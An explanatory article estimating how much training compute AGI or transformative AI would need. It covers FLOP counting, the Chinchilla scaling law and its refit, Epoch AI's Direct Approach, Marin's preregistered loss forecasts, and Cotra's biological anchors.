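# How much compute AGI or superintelligence would need, and whether decentralised training could supply it

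## What do training compute, scaling laws and AGI mean?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Language models improve in a regular way as training compute grows, and since 2020 researchers have extrapolated this pattern to estimate how much compute it would take to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Their estimates differ by many orders of magnitude.

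The amount of compute AGI needs also affects who could build it. Frontier runs, the largest training runs of their time, take place in data centres owned mostly by a few very large companies. Decentralised training would instead link machines with many different owners over ordinary internet connections. Whether that could produce AGI depends first on how much compute is needed.

### Counting operations

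Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication. A FLOP count is a total, whereas FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed. Training a large model takes something like 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) or more, so people in the field compare training runs in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is two orders of magnitude larger than one of 10²⁴.

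The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page lists its speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training, but only with "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros. Without sparsity, the speed is half that, just under 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Using 8-bit numbers instead doubles the speed. To add up chips of different makes, the research institute Epoch AI compares their peak 8-bit speeds, so its *AI Chip Sales* database counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

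Training runs don't reach the speed on a chip's specification sheet because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. The share of theoretical speed that goes into useful training work, called utilisation, is typically 30–50% in large runs, according to Epoch AI. An H100 at 40% utilisation does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

How many operations does a given model need? Two quantities nearly settle it. One is N, the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. The other is D, the number of tokens in the training text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted the work for a single token. In the forward pass, where the model computes its guess at the next token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes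 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter so that the guess improves, costs about twice as much, because it has to trace the error back both to the parameters and to the signals passing between layers. That adds 4N. The total is 6N per token, and for the whole run

C = 6ND.

The rule leaves out some computation that grows with the length of text a model reads at once. This omission is small for large models reading short texts, but larger for very long texts. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, N should count only the parameters in use.

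Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) on 2 trillion tokens of text (2 × 10¹²) takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a single H100 would need 3 billion seconds, or about 95 years. A thousand of them would need 35 days. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two ways to estimate training compute: count the operations from the model's design and data, or multiply the number of chips by their speed, their utilisation and the length of the run. Outsiders need the second method when a company does not disclose its parameter and token counts.

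### Loss and the Chinchilla law

During training, a language model reads text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, averaged over the text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. A loss of 1.97 corresponds to a typical probability of about one in seven. Lower is better, but losses are comparable only between models tested on the same text, split into tokens the same way.

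Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute. Each doubling of the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. They concluded that most of any extra compute should go into larger models, so that ten times the compute would go to a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and found that model size and data should instead grow in roughly equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher model, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions, against 60.0% for Gopher.

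Their formula, now usually called the Chinchilla scaling law, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can fully foresee what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the penalty for the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the penalty for its limited training text. Researchers estimate the five constants by fitting the formula to the results of many small training runs.

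The original constants were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, had no access to DeepMind's data, so they recovered some 240 data points from a published graph, reading model size and compute from the position of each dot and loss from its colour. DeepMind's fitting program, it turned out, had stopped before it reached the best fit. It had also produced error bars so narrow that honest ones of that width would have taken some 600,000 training runs. The refitted law is

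L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

The exponents carry standard errors of about 0.02. The constant B is much shakier, with a standard error of 1,293.

The formula implies a best way to divide a fixed budget. If C is fixed, so is the product of N and D, and a model twice as large can see only half as much text. One penalty shrinks while the other grows. Here are three ways to spend the 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of the example above, with losses computed from the refitted law:

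| Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Penalty for model size | Penalty for data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 20 trillion | 0.160 | 0.028 | 2.01 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.96 |
| 1 trillion | 200 billion | 0.032 | 0.153 | 2.00 |

Loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, which is roughly where the two penalties are equal, because the exponents are so close. For this budget, that point is at about 105 billion parameters and 1.9 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter. The small differences in the last column correspond to large differences in compute. With a good split, a fifth of the budget or less would have matched either of the lopsided runs.

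This is because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If the split stays optimal, the part of the loss above E is proportional to C^-0.178. Ten times the compute removes about a third of it. Halving it takes roughly fifty times the compute, and halving it again takes another factor of fifty. Any compute estimate that requires a loss very close to E will therefore be enormous, and small changes in the exponents will change it greatly.

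With the best split, a hundredfold increase in compute requires about ten times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a compute-optimal model with 10 trillion parameters would need 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP and 216 trillion tokens.

### How far the formula can be trusted

The rule of thumb from this work, about 20 tokens per parameter, has held up fairly well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the original paper were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that the ratio stayed near 20 whichever count they used. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) gets a ratio of about 36 from Chinchilla's own data by holding the exponents fixed and fitting only the other constants. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, examined a popular shortcut that Meta used for its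 Llama 3 models to find the best split between parameters and training text. At the scale of the largest Llama 3 model, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the shortcut overestimated the ideal amount of text by about 60%, but this would waste only 6.5% of the compute budget, so the exact split doesn't seem to matter much near the optimum.

Companies often deliberately ignore the ratio. The ratio minimises loss for a fixed training budget, but a company that will run a model billions of times would rather have a smaller one that is cheaper to run. The models listed in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) range from about 1 token per parameter for Gopher to about 1,875 for the smallest Llama 3.

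The formula is less secure than the ratio. It adds its two penalties together, which assumes that the value of more text doesn't depend on the size of the model. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, found that this produces errors when N and D are badly out of balance, and raised the sum of the penalties to a power of its own to correct them. In the study's own training runs, this cut the average error on models well beyond the fitted range from 5.2% to 0.7%. On a second, larger set of runs, the same test showed almost no gain (2.5% against 2.3%), so the correction may matter less than the first result suggests. Still, a 5% error is large here, because on a loss near 2 it comes to 0.1, which is most of the distance between the middle row of the table and the floor E.

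Extrapolation is the most serious problem in estimating how much compute AGI would need. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs, including the Chinchilla data that Besiroglu's team had recovered, and searched for the most and least optimistic curves that matched each set at least as well as the standard fit. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest run in the data, the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of that spread comes from careless fitting, which better software can remove, but on artificial data two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold. Estimates of AGI compute based on scaling laws usually extrapolate much further than 300 times beyond the data.

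### Different targets, different numbers

A scaling law predicts a model's loss, but not directly what the model can do. There is some reason to think that loss and ability move together. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* cites work in which average scores over broad collections of tasks rose smoothly with scale, even where scores on single tasks jumped. Still, nobody can use a scaling law alone to work out the loss at which a model could do an accountant's job. Each estimate of the compute needed for AGI therefore has to add its own assumptions about how compute relates to ability, and its own definition of AGI.

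Tom Davidson's report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy gives the most exact definition of AGI in this literature. Davidson's AGI could "readily" perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, where a cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that a human brain does. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year. Many narrow systems working together would count as AGI. Davidson defines superintelligence as AI that very significantly surpasses humans at nearly all of those tasks. Here it means, somewhat more specifically, AI that far outperforms the best human experts.

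Other researchers avoid the term AGI when setting a target. Epoch AI argues in its framework that the usual definitions leave open whether a system must beat every human, the top tenth or the median one, and that a set of narrow programs might change the world before AGI does. Its target is transformative AI, which changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 Bio Anchors framework has the same target and starts from comparisons with biology, such as the computing power of the human brain. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, estimated the compute needed for a model whose long texts a trained judge could not reliably tell from human ones. They regard that amount as a soft upper bound for transformative AI, since a system might do a job very well without doing it the way a human would.

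Compute estimates depend heavily on the level of capability chosen as the target. Davidson's report gives a median of 10³⁶ FLOP for AGI, but estimates that AI able to do only 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, would need about 10,000 times less. Davidson thought anything from ten times to a hundred million times less was plausible. Two researchers who agree on how AI scales could therefore publish estimates four orders of magnitude apart because one is estimating the compute for 20% of these tasks and the other for all of them.

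Estimates of the compute needed for AGI also depend on the algorithms used. Davidson's 10³⁶ FLOP is for training with 2020 methods, and better methods need fewer operations for the same result. The standard way to account for this is effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. If methods have become ten times more efficient since 2020, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP today counts as 10²⁶ FLOP in 2020 terms. Davidson openly states the strong assumption behind this conversion, which is that some amount of compute, however large, would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 methods, so every later idea only reduces the amount needed. If AGI needs a new idea that no amount of compute could replace, the conversion fails.

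### Compute required and compute available

Once the target and reference year are fixed, we can compare the FLOP a system requires with the FLOP somebody can supply. Supply is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, utilisation and running time. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. If all 16 million had trained a single model for a year, at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, they would have supplied about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Davidson's median estimate of the requirement is five million times larger, without accounting for improvements in algorithms since 2020.

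Nobody could have assembled such a run, because the chips have different owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's data on chip users. A group training a model without those five owners' chips would have to use the remaining 29%, along with the graphics cards in people's homes, which these counts of dedicated AI chips leave out.

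## How much compute before a model's text cannot be told from a human's?

The better a language model is, the more text a reader needs to tell its writing from a person's. Barnett and Besiroglu used this to estimate compute, in a method known as Epoch AI's Direct Approach. From a model's loss, they estimated how much it could write before a reader could identify it as a model, then used a scaling law to find the compute needed to reach any chosen length. They offered the method as an alternative to estimates based on the human brain, which in Cotra's version spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude.

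### From loss to evidence

In the Chinchilla formula, loss is the sum of a floor E, a penalty for limited model size and a penalty for limited data. If E is the true unpredictability of human writing, the loss above E measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real ones. This excess is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The method works because this divergence is also the average amount of evidence each token of human text gives about whether a human or the model wrote it.

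Suppose that in some context people choose "big" over "large" 60% of the time and a model does so 53% of the time. A judge who knows both figures and sees "big" multiplies the odds on a human author by 0.60/0.53, or 1.13. On seeing "large", the judge multiplies them by 0.40/0.47, or 0.85. In a long human text, "big" appears often enough to outweigh the larger drops from "large", so the natural logarithm of the odds rises by an average of 0.01 nats per choice. The nat is the natural-logarithm unit in which researchers also give loss. If the model wrote the text, the logarithm falls at almost the same rate.

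An ideal judge knows how probable any text is under both the model and human writing, and starts at even odds. With an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token, each token multiplies the odds in favour of the correct answer by about 1.01. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 therefore takes ln(100)/0.01 ≈ 460 tokens, or about two thirds of a page. At an excess of 0.1 nats, it takes 46 tokens.

Barnett and Besiroglu let the judge stop sooner, at 90% confidence. Their formula also accounts for cases where the judge stops at the wrong answer, and at 0.01 nats it gives an average of 176 tokens. To apply it to real language, where each word depends on the words before it, they assume that a text's statistics stay the same throughout. They acknowledge that this isn't strictly true.

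### Human judges

No human reader knows the probability of every word. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a person gathers evidence as the ideal judge does, but slower by a constant factor, the "slowdown". With a slowdown of 50, a person needs 23,000 tokens instead of the ideal judge's 460. The result is the same if a person notices only one clue in fifty. Someone checking a picture for signs of AI, for example, looks for odd artefacts and misses the evidence in individual pixels.

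They had no measurement of the slowdown, so they averaged guesses from Epoch's staff, which gave a wide distribution with a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th percentile of about 289. They also designed an experiment that could replace the guesses. Volunteers would uncover a text word by word, stop when they were 90% sure who wrote it, and earn rewards for speed and good calibration. The experiment would also test whether the slowdown is constant, which seems doubtful. A person may read thousands of words without noticing a slight preference for the word "big", but notice at once when a dead character reappears.

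### What each further cut costs

The refitted Chinchilla law gives the compute needed for each level of excess loss, if the developer splits that compute well between parameters and training text. The table is for a judge who wants odds of 100 to 1.

| Excess loss (nats per token) | Tokens an ideal judge needs | Tokens a human judge needs (slowdown 50) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
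| 0.1 | 46 | 2,300 | 7 × 10²⁴ |
| 0.05 | 92 | 4,600 | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 0.01 | 460 | 23,000 | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| 0.005 | 920 | 46,000 | 1.4 × 10³² |
| 0.001 | 4,600 | 230,000 | 1.2 × 10³⁶ |

Each halving of the excess takes about 50 times the compute, so cutting it tenfold takes about 400,000 times. A model needs the same increase to pass for human over text ten times as long, such as a hundred pages instead of ten.

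The compute in the row for 0.01 nats is already about 15 times what all the AI chips running at the end of 2025 could have supplied in a year. The best split of that much compute is a model with 200 trillion parameters trained on 2.5 quadrillion tokens of text. The formula doesn't account for whether that much useful text exists.

### The distribution, and why it is an upper bound

Barnett and Besiroglu use chess to illustrate how to choose the length of text. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a program's play from a human grandmaster's, the program will usually get through a whole game undetected, because few games last that long. It is then probably about as good as a grandmaster. There is no such natural length for transformative AI, so Epoch's staff guessed again. Their 15th percentile was 3,129 tokens, the length of a fairly long essay, and their 85th was 141,714, the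 length of a book.

The two distributions have medians of about 53 for the slowdown and about 21,000 tokens for the length. Together, at 90% confidence, these medians require an excess loss of about 0.0045 nats. The paper used DeepMind's original constants for the Chinchilla law, with exponents of 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data, and got a median requirement of around 10³⁵ FLOP. The middle 70% of the distribution runs from roughly 10²⁸ to 10⁴² FLOP. With the refitted constants, which correct a faulty fit, the same guesses about judges and texts give a median of about 3 × 10³² FLOP, a few hundred times less.

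The low end of the original distribution included amounts of compute that companies had already used, up to about 10²⁵ FLOP at the time, without producing transformative AI. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore treated each successive training run as a chance for transformative AI to arrive, and shifted probability smoothly towards larger amounts of compute because it hadn't. They didn't just cut off everything below 10²⁵ FLOP, because failure at that level also makes success at 2 × 10²⁵ less likely.

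They call the result a soft upper bound. It is an upper bound because imitating an expert is harder than being as competent as one. If nobody can tell a model's work from an expert's, the model must be at least as good as the expert. But a model can be that good without imitating people. For example, a Go program can beat everyone with moves that no human would choose. A model might therefore transform the economy long before it could write a book that a hostile reader would mistake for a human's. The bound is soft because it depends on all the guesses used to calculate it. It is also based on the methods of its day, and better ones would lower it.

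### Can the curve be trusted that far?

Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so reaching 3 × 10³² FLOP means extending the curve by a factor of about 500 million. The best public evidence on how well such extensions work comes from Marin, an open project that David Hall and Percy Liang began at Stanford in 2024 and the non-profit Open Athena now runs. Marin publishes its forecasts before its large runs start, so nobody can adjust the curve afterwards.

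Marin's Delphi suite is a series of models trained with a single recipe on budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. The team fitted a scaling law to the smaller models and forecast the final loss of the largest, which had 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. According to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the documentation for one of the models, the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss and used 300 times less compute than the largest run.

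A harder test followed when the project switched to mixture-of-experts models. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gave a forecast loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active on each token. The actual loss was lower than forecast, by less than 1% according to *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026).

These percentages understate the error because they are shares of the total loss, most of which is the floor E. If Marin's curve resembles the refitted Chinchilla law, a 0.2% error in the loss at this scale is equivalent to misjudging the compute by about 12%, and a 1% error by about 75%. Both would still be very small errors for an estimate of AGI compute, where people disagree by factors of a thousand.

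In August 2026 Marin started a much larger run, with 535 billion parameters (23 billion active) and 18 trillion tokens, or about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a forecast of the model's score on Paloma, based on runs 300 times smaller. Paloma is a benchmark that measures how well a model predicts text from many sources. Open Athena called the forecast a lower bound on performance because the team meant to keep improving the model during training. About two weeks in, Hall wrote that the run was matching the predictions and going "almost boringly well".

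*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that the run finished on 5 November, ahead of its planned end date of 1 December. This shows that the team could complete it, but whether the forecast was right depends on the final Paloma score. The training loss is a poor substitute because the team changed the mix of training text during the run. Dial notes that an earlier Marin model, Snowball, had a lower loss partly because its training text contained more code, which is easier to predict. Snowball came within 1% of its own target.

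A careful team with a stable recipe can extrapolate a curve 300-fold and come close to the actual result. The Direct Approach needs the equivalent of three or four such extrapolations in a row, with no training run in between to correct them. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that equally good fits can give compute estimates that differ 14-fold or more after a single 300-fold extrapolation, which suggests that the error could build up quickly. The usual error bars are little help, because *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, found in simulations that standard confidence intervals were too narrow for predictions beyond the budgets in the data.

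The Direct Approach depends on the gap between a model's loss and E, the floor set by the unpredictability of human text. Nobody has measured E, and Marin's tests don't address this problem. Researchers only infer E by fitting a curve to models' losses. DeepMind's original fit put it at 1.69 nats, and the refit, using much the same data, put it at 1.82. The two estimates differ by 0.13 nats, but the method requires the gap to be known to within a few thousandths. If the true value were 1.69, an ideal judge could still tell a model with a loss of 1.82 from a human in about 36 tokens. This seems to me the most serious weakness of the method, because good forecasts of total loss at today's scale do almost nothing to reduce the uncertainty in E.

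A scaling law also describes a single training method, and methods change over time. OpenAI has published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from then on, seven times faster. The figures are plotted by release date, so they don't show how much of the acceleration came from more compute and how much from better methods. Still, extending the 2022–2025 trend would have greatly underestimated how fast the loss fell in 2026.

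### Does low loss amount to ability?

Even a perfect forecast of loss would not show what the model can do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published those figures to argue that developers should compare their models by loss and base shared safety standards partly on it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He agrees that loss is good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But loss does not measure the effects of the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes.

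The Japanese news site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), listed the losses of four OpenAI models beside their scores on AECI, the capability index in Anthropic's reply:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with practically the same loss, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so loss alone would have ranked these two models in the wrong order.

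This shows that models can gain skills without any fall in loss, which is consistent with the Direct Approach because it gives only an upper bound on the compute needed. A model whose text passes for an expert's but which can't do the expert's job would refute the bound. GPT-4.5 doesn't refute it, because having a lower loss than o3 falls far short of being indistinguishable from a person.

A more serious weakness of the bound is that it depends on whose text the model imitates. A perfect imitator of the average web page would be about as competent as the people who write web pages. Much skilled work also leaves little trace in writing. An accountant files a report but usually doesn't record the hour spent finding out why two totals disagreed. Barnett and Besiroglu's formal argument avoids these problems by comparing the model with experts at one particular task. But their estimate for transformative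 AI uses a scaling law for general text, so it depends on general text containing enough of the work.

### Long tasks

In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), computer scientist Boaz Barak pointed out that a model that is right 95% of the time may go "off the rails" in a conversation of more than 20 steps. If every step has to be right and the errors are independent, the model gets through 20 steps only 36% of the time. To get through 95% of the time, it would need an error rate of about 0.25% per step, a twentyfold cut. If errors fell only as fast as excess loss does, that cut would take roughly 20 million times the compute.

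Loss is a poor guide here because researchers measure it on human text. The model predicts each token from what a human really wrote up to that point, so its own mistakes never affect its later predictions. When the model generates text itself, one slip can lead it into a situation that no human text contains, where its next guess is worse. A judge reading this output might then catch the model much sooner than the loss would lead us to expect, and the "big" and "large" example, in which evidence built up equally fast in both directions, would not represent long texts well.

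Long tasks are also rare in the data. The models behind the Chinchilla law processed about 2,000 tokens at a time, so their loss doesn't measure whether page 200 of a book agrees with page 3. Averaging also hides errors on tokens that depend on much earlier text. If one token in 10,000 depends on a decision made long before, and a model incurs one extra nat of loss on each of them, its average loss rises by only 0.0001 nats.

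The Direct Approach partly accounts for long-range consistency by requiring long texts. A model that contradicts itself every few chapters fails a book-length test, however good its sentences are. But the paper's estimate of the compute needed to pass comes from a curve fitted to short passages.

The practical limits have also eased since 2022. Barak noted that in a standard design, the compute needed to read a text grows with the square of its length, and that GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at once. Hall reports that Marin extended Snowball to 262,000 tokens. In the 535-billion-parameter model, three of every four attention layers, the parts that relate words to each other, look back only 2,048 tokens, which avoids most of the extra compute. Errors need not pile up if a system can detect a mistake and try again. Barak suggested training a small model to check answers and having it choose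 among several from a large one.

In the same essay, Barak guesses that 10 to 100 trillion parameters might be enough for a system that works about as well as an above-average employee in many remote jobs, though perhaps not reliably or cheaply enough for wide use. Training a model of that size on 20 tokens per parameter would take between 10²⁸ and 10³⁰ FLOP. This is well below the Direct Approach's median with either set of constants, as one would expect if that median is an upper bound.

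### Small gains in loss, large gains in skill

From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by only 3%, while the capability index rose by ten points. Part of the reason is that most of the loss is a floor that no model can get below. Halving the excess above that floor, from 0.02 nats to 0.01, lowers a total loss of 1.84 by only about half a percent, but it doubles the length of text a model can write before a judge can tell it from a human's. The Direct Approach handles this well because it uses the excess rather than the total.

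Test scores can hide progress in another way. On a multiple-choice question, a model may raise the probability of the right answer from 5% to 20% and still get no credit, because it gives another answer a higher probability. Marin found this pattern in Delphi, where scores on hard benchmarks stayed near chance below about 10²¹ FLOP while the probability of the right answer improved smoothly. The team therefore predicts that probability from compute, then converts it into a test score with an S-shaped curve fitted to other groups' models. This works for tests that some existing model can already partly pass, but for a job that no model can yet do, there are no scores to fit the curve to.

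Average loss can also hide uneven progress. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) covers 255 models trained on budgets of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, and distinguishes the initial gap between two kinds of text from the rate at which each improves with scale. If a model's predictions improve quickly on casual English but slowly on engineering reports, its average loss can fall as predicted while the skill an employer wants improves more slowly. Estimating the compute needed for a particular job would require a scaling curve for text from that job, but nearly all the curves in public use are for general text.

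## How much compute do comparisons with the human brain imply?

The human brain can do the intellectual work AGI would have to do, and researchers can roughly estimate how much computation it performs. They can use that figure as a starting point for estimating training compute without knowing what loss a particular job requires. *Now THIS is forecasting* explains that this method is indirect because it estimates a stand-in for performance, whereas Epoch AI's Direct Approach starts from measured scaling laws.

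Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) contains the best-known estimate of this kind. The estimate is for transformative AI, which Cotra defined in an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Nobody knows which biological quantity is the best guide, so Cotra used six, called anchors, and gave each a probability. All six estimates assume the training methods of 2020.

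### From brain to model

The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other, and each carries a signal about once a second. If one signal counts as about one operation, the brain performs up to 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), and Cotra used that figure as the central estimate. A single H100 GPU is about that fast at 16-bit precision.

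A model of similar ability would probably need more compute than the brain, because human-made things tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. In a brief comparison by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, the human-made versions typically used ten to a thousand times as much energy. Cotra settled on a factor of ten, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which the model does as much as a person does in one second.

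The number of parameters matters because larger models need more training data. In ordinary neural networks, each parameter takes part in 1 to 100 operations every time the model runs. Cotra estimated that a model would have to run between once every ten seconds and ten times a second to match human speech and reactions. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second. At a middling value of about 30, a model doing 10¹⁶ operations a second would have 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. That is slightly fewer than Cotra's figure for the number of synapses in the brain, and about 560 times as many as Marin's 535-billion-parameter model has.

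### Effective horizon length

Cotra estimated, drawing largely on the 2020 scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, that a model with P parameters needs about 1,700 × P^0.8 data points. For 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, that comes to 6.5 × 10¹⁴, or about two data points per parameter.

The cost of a data point depends on the effective horizon length, which is how long the model must act before it learns whether it did well. A language model that predicts the next token finds out at once, so its horizon is about one second of human reading. A model learning to run a company might have to wait years to find out whether a decision was good, and it uses compute all that time. Training compute is therefore

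C = F × H × KP^α,

where F is the FLOP per subjective second, H is the horizon in subjective seconds, and KP^α is the number of data points.

If the horizon is 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds, each data point takes 10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁴ = 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points take 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. The training data would amount to about 650 billion years of experience. Cotra's own median for this horizon is about seven times lower, at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, because it is based on full probability distributions for the inputs, not just their central values.

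The horizon was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty, and anything from one second to several years seemed plausible. Compute rises in proportion to it, so a one-year horizon needs about a million times as much as a 32-second one.

The argument for a long horizon is that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Standard training methods are far less efficient. DeepMind's AlphaStar practised the video game StarCraft for the equivalent of 400,000 years, while human professionals need a few years. Cotra doubted that researchers could design a much more efficient learning method by hand, and expected them to train models to become good learners instead. Testing which of two models learns better might require watching each one learn for months. Evolution also selected animals for their ability to learn, and testing each animal took a generation.

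Several things could shorten the horizon. People can reward a sensible step without waiting for the final outcome, and a long chain of reasoning consists of short steps that a model can learn separately. Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to long ones. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about 20 minutes.

A model would probably learn from a mixture of short and long tasks, and its effective horizon, the average across those tasks, depends heavily on the mixture. Cotra considered a case in which a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on up to tasks lasting 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

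### The six anchors

Three of the anchors use the calculation above with different horizons. Here are all six, with the probability Cotra gave to each:

| Anchor | Basis | Median (FLOP) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | Model of roughly brain size, horizon around 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
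| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, horizon of years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | Model of roughly brain size, horizon around 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | Model of roughly brain size, horizon around one year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

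The lifetime anchor starts from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s over a billion seconds, which is only 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand, partly because AI models need far more data than people and babies are born with some knowledge built in by evolution. The median rose by another factor of ten because companies could already afford the smallest amounts of compute in the distribution but had not produced transformative AI.

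The genome anchor assumes that evolution searched through compact genomes rather than all possible brains. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, which would mean learning far fewer parameters over long horizons. Cotra was sceptical because a mouse's genome is about as large as ours. If the anchor were right, training a mouse-like model that could master a new video game in about an hour would have cost only a few million dollars, and nobody had built one.

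For the evolution anchor, Cotra treated the average ancestor as a tiny worm whose nervous system does 10,000 operations a second. Multiplying that rate by 10²¹ such animals alive at any time and by 10¹⁶ seconds gives a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP.

### How the inputs changed

Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) used a less demanding definition of transformative AI than the original report, which described a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially in science. By 2022, Cotra thought automating most AI research would be enough, because faster AI research would soon produce systems that could do the rest. Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them. Such a model also wouldn't need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, which made short horizons more plausible.

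Cotra therefore gave significant weight to a new anchor, "GPT-N", a language model scaled up to roughly brain size. With a horizon of one second, the formula above gives about 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

The Chinchilla results, by contrast, raised Cotra's estimate. They imply that data should grow in proportion to parameters, rather than to their 0.8th power. At 20 tokens per parameter, a brain-sized model needs about nine times as many data points as in the original calculation. As a reader of the update pointed out, this is odd, because Chinchilla showed developers how to reach a given loss with less compute. The estimate rose because Cotra's method fixes the model's size in advance.

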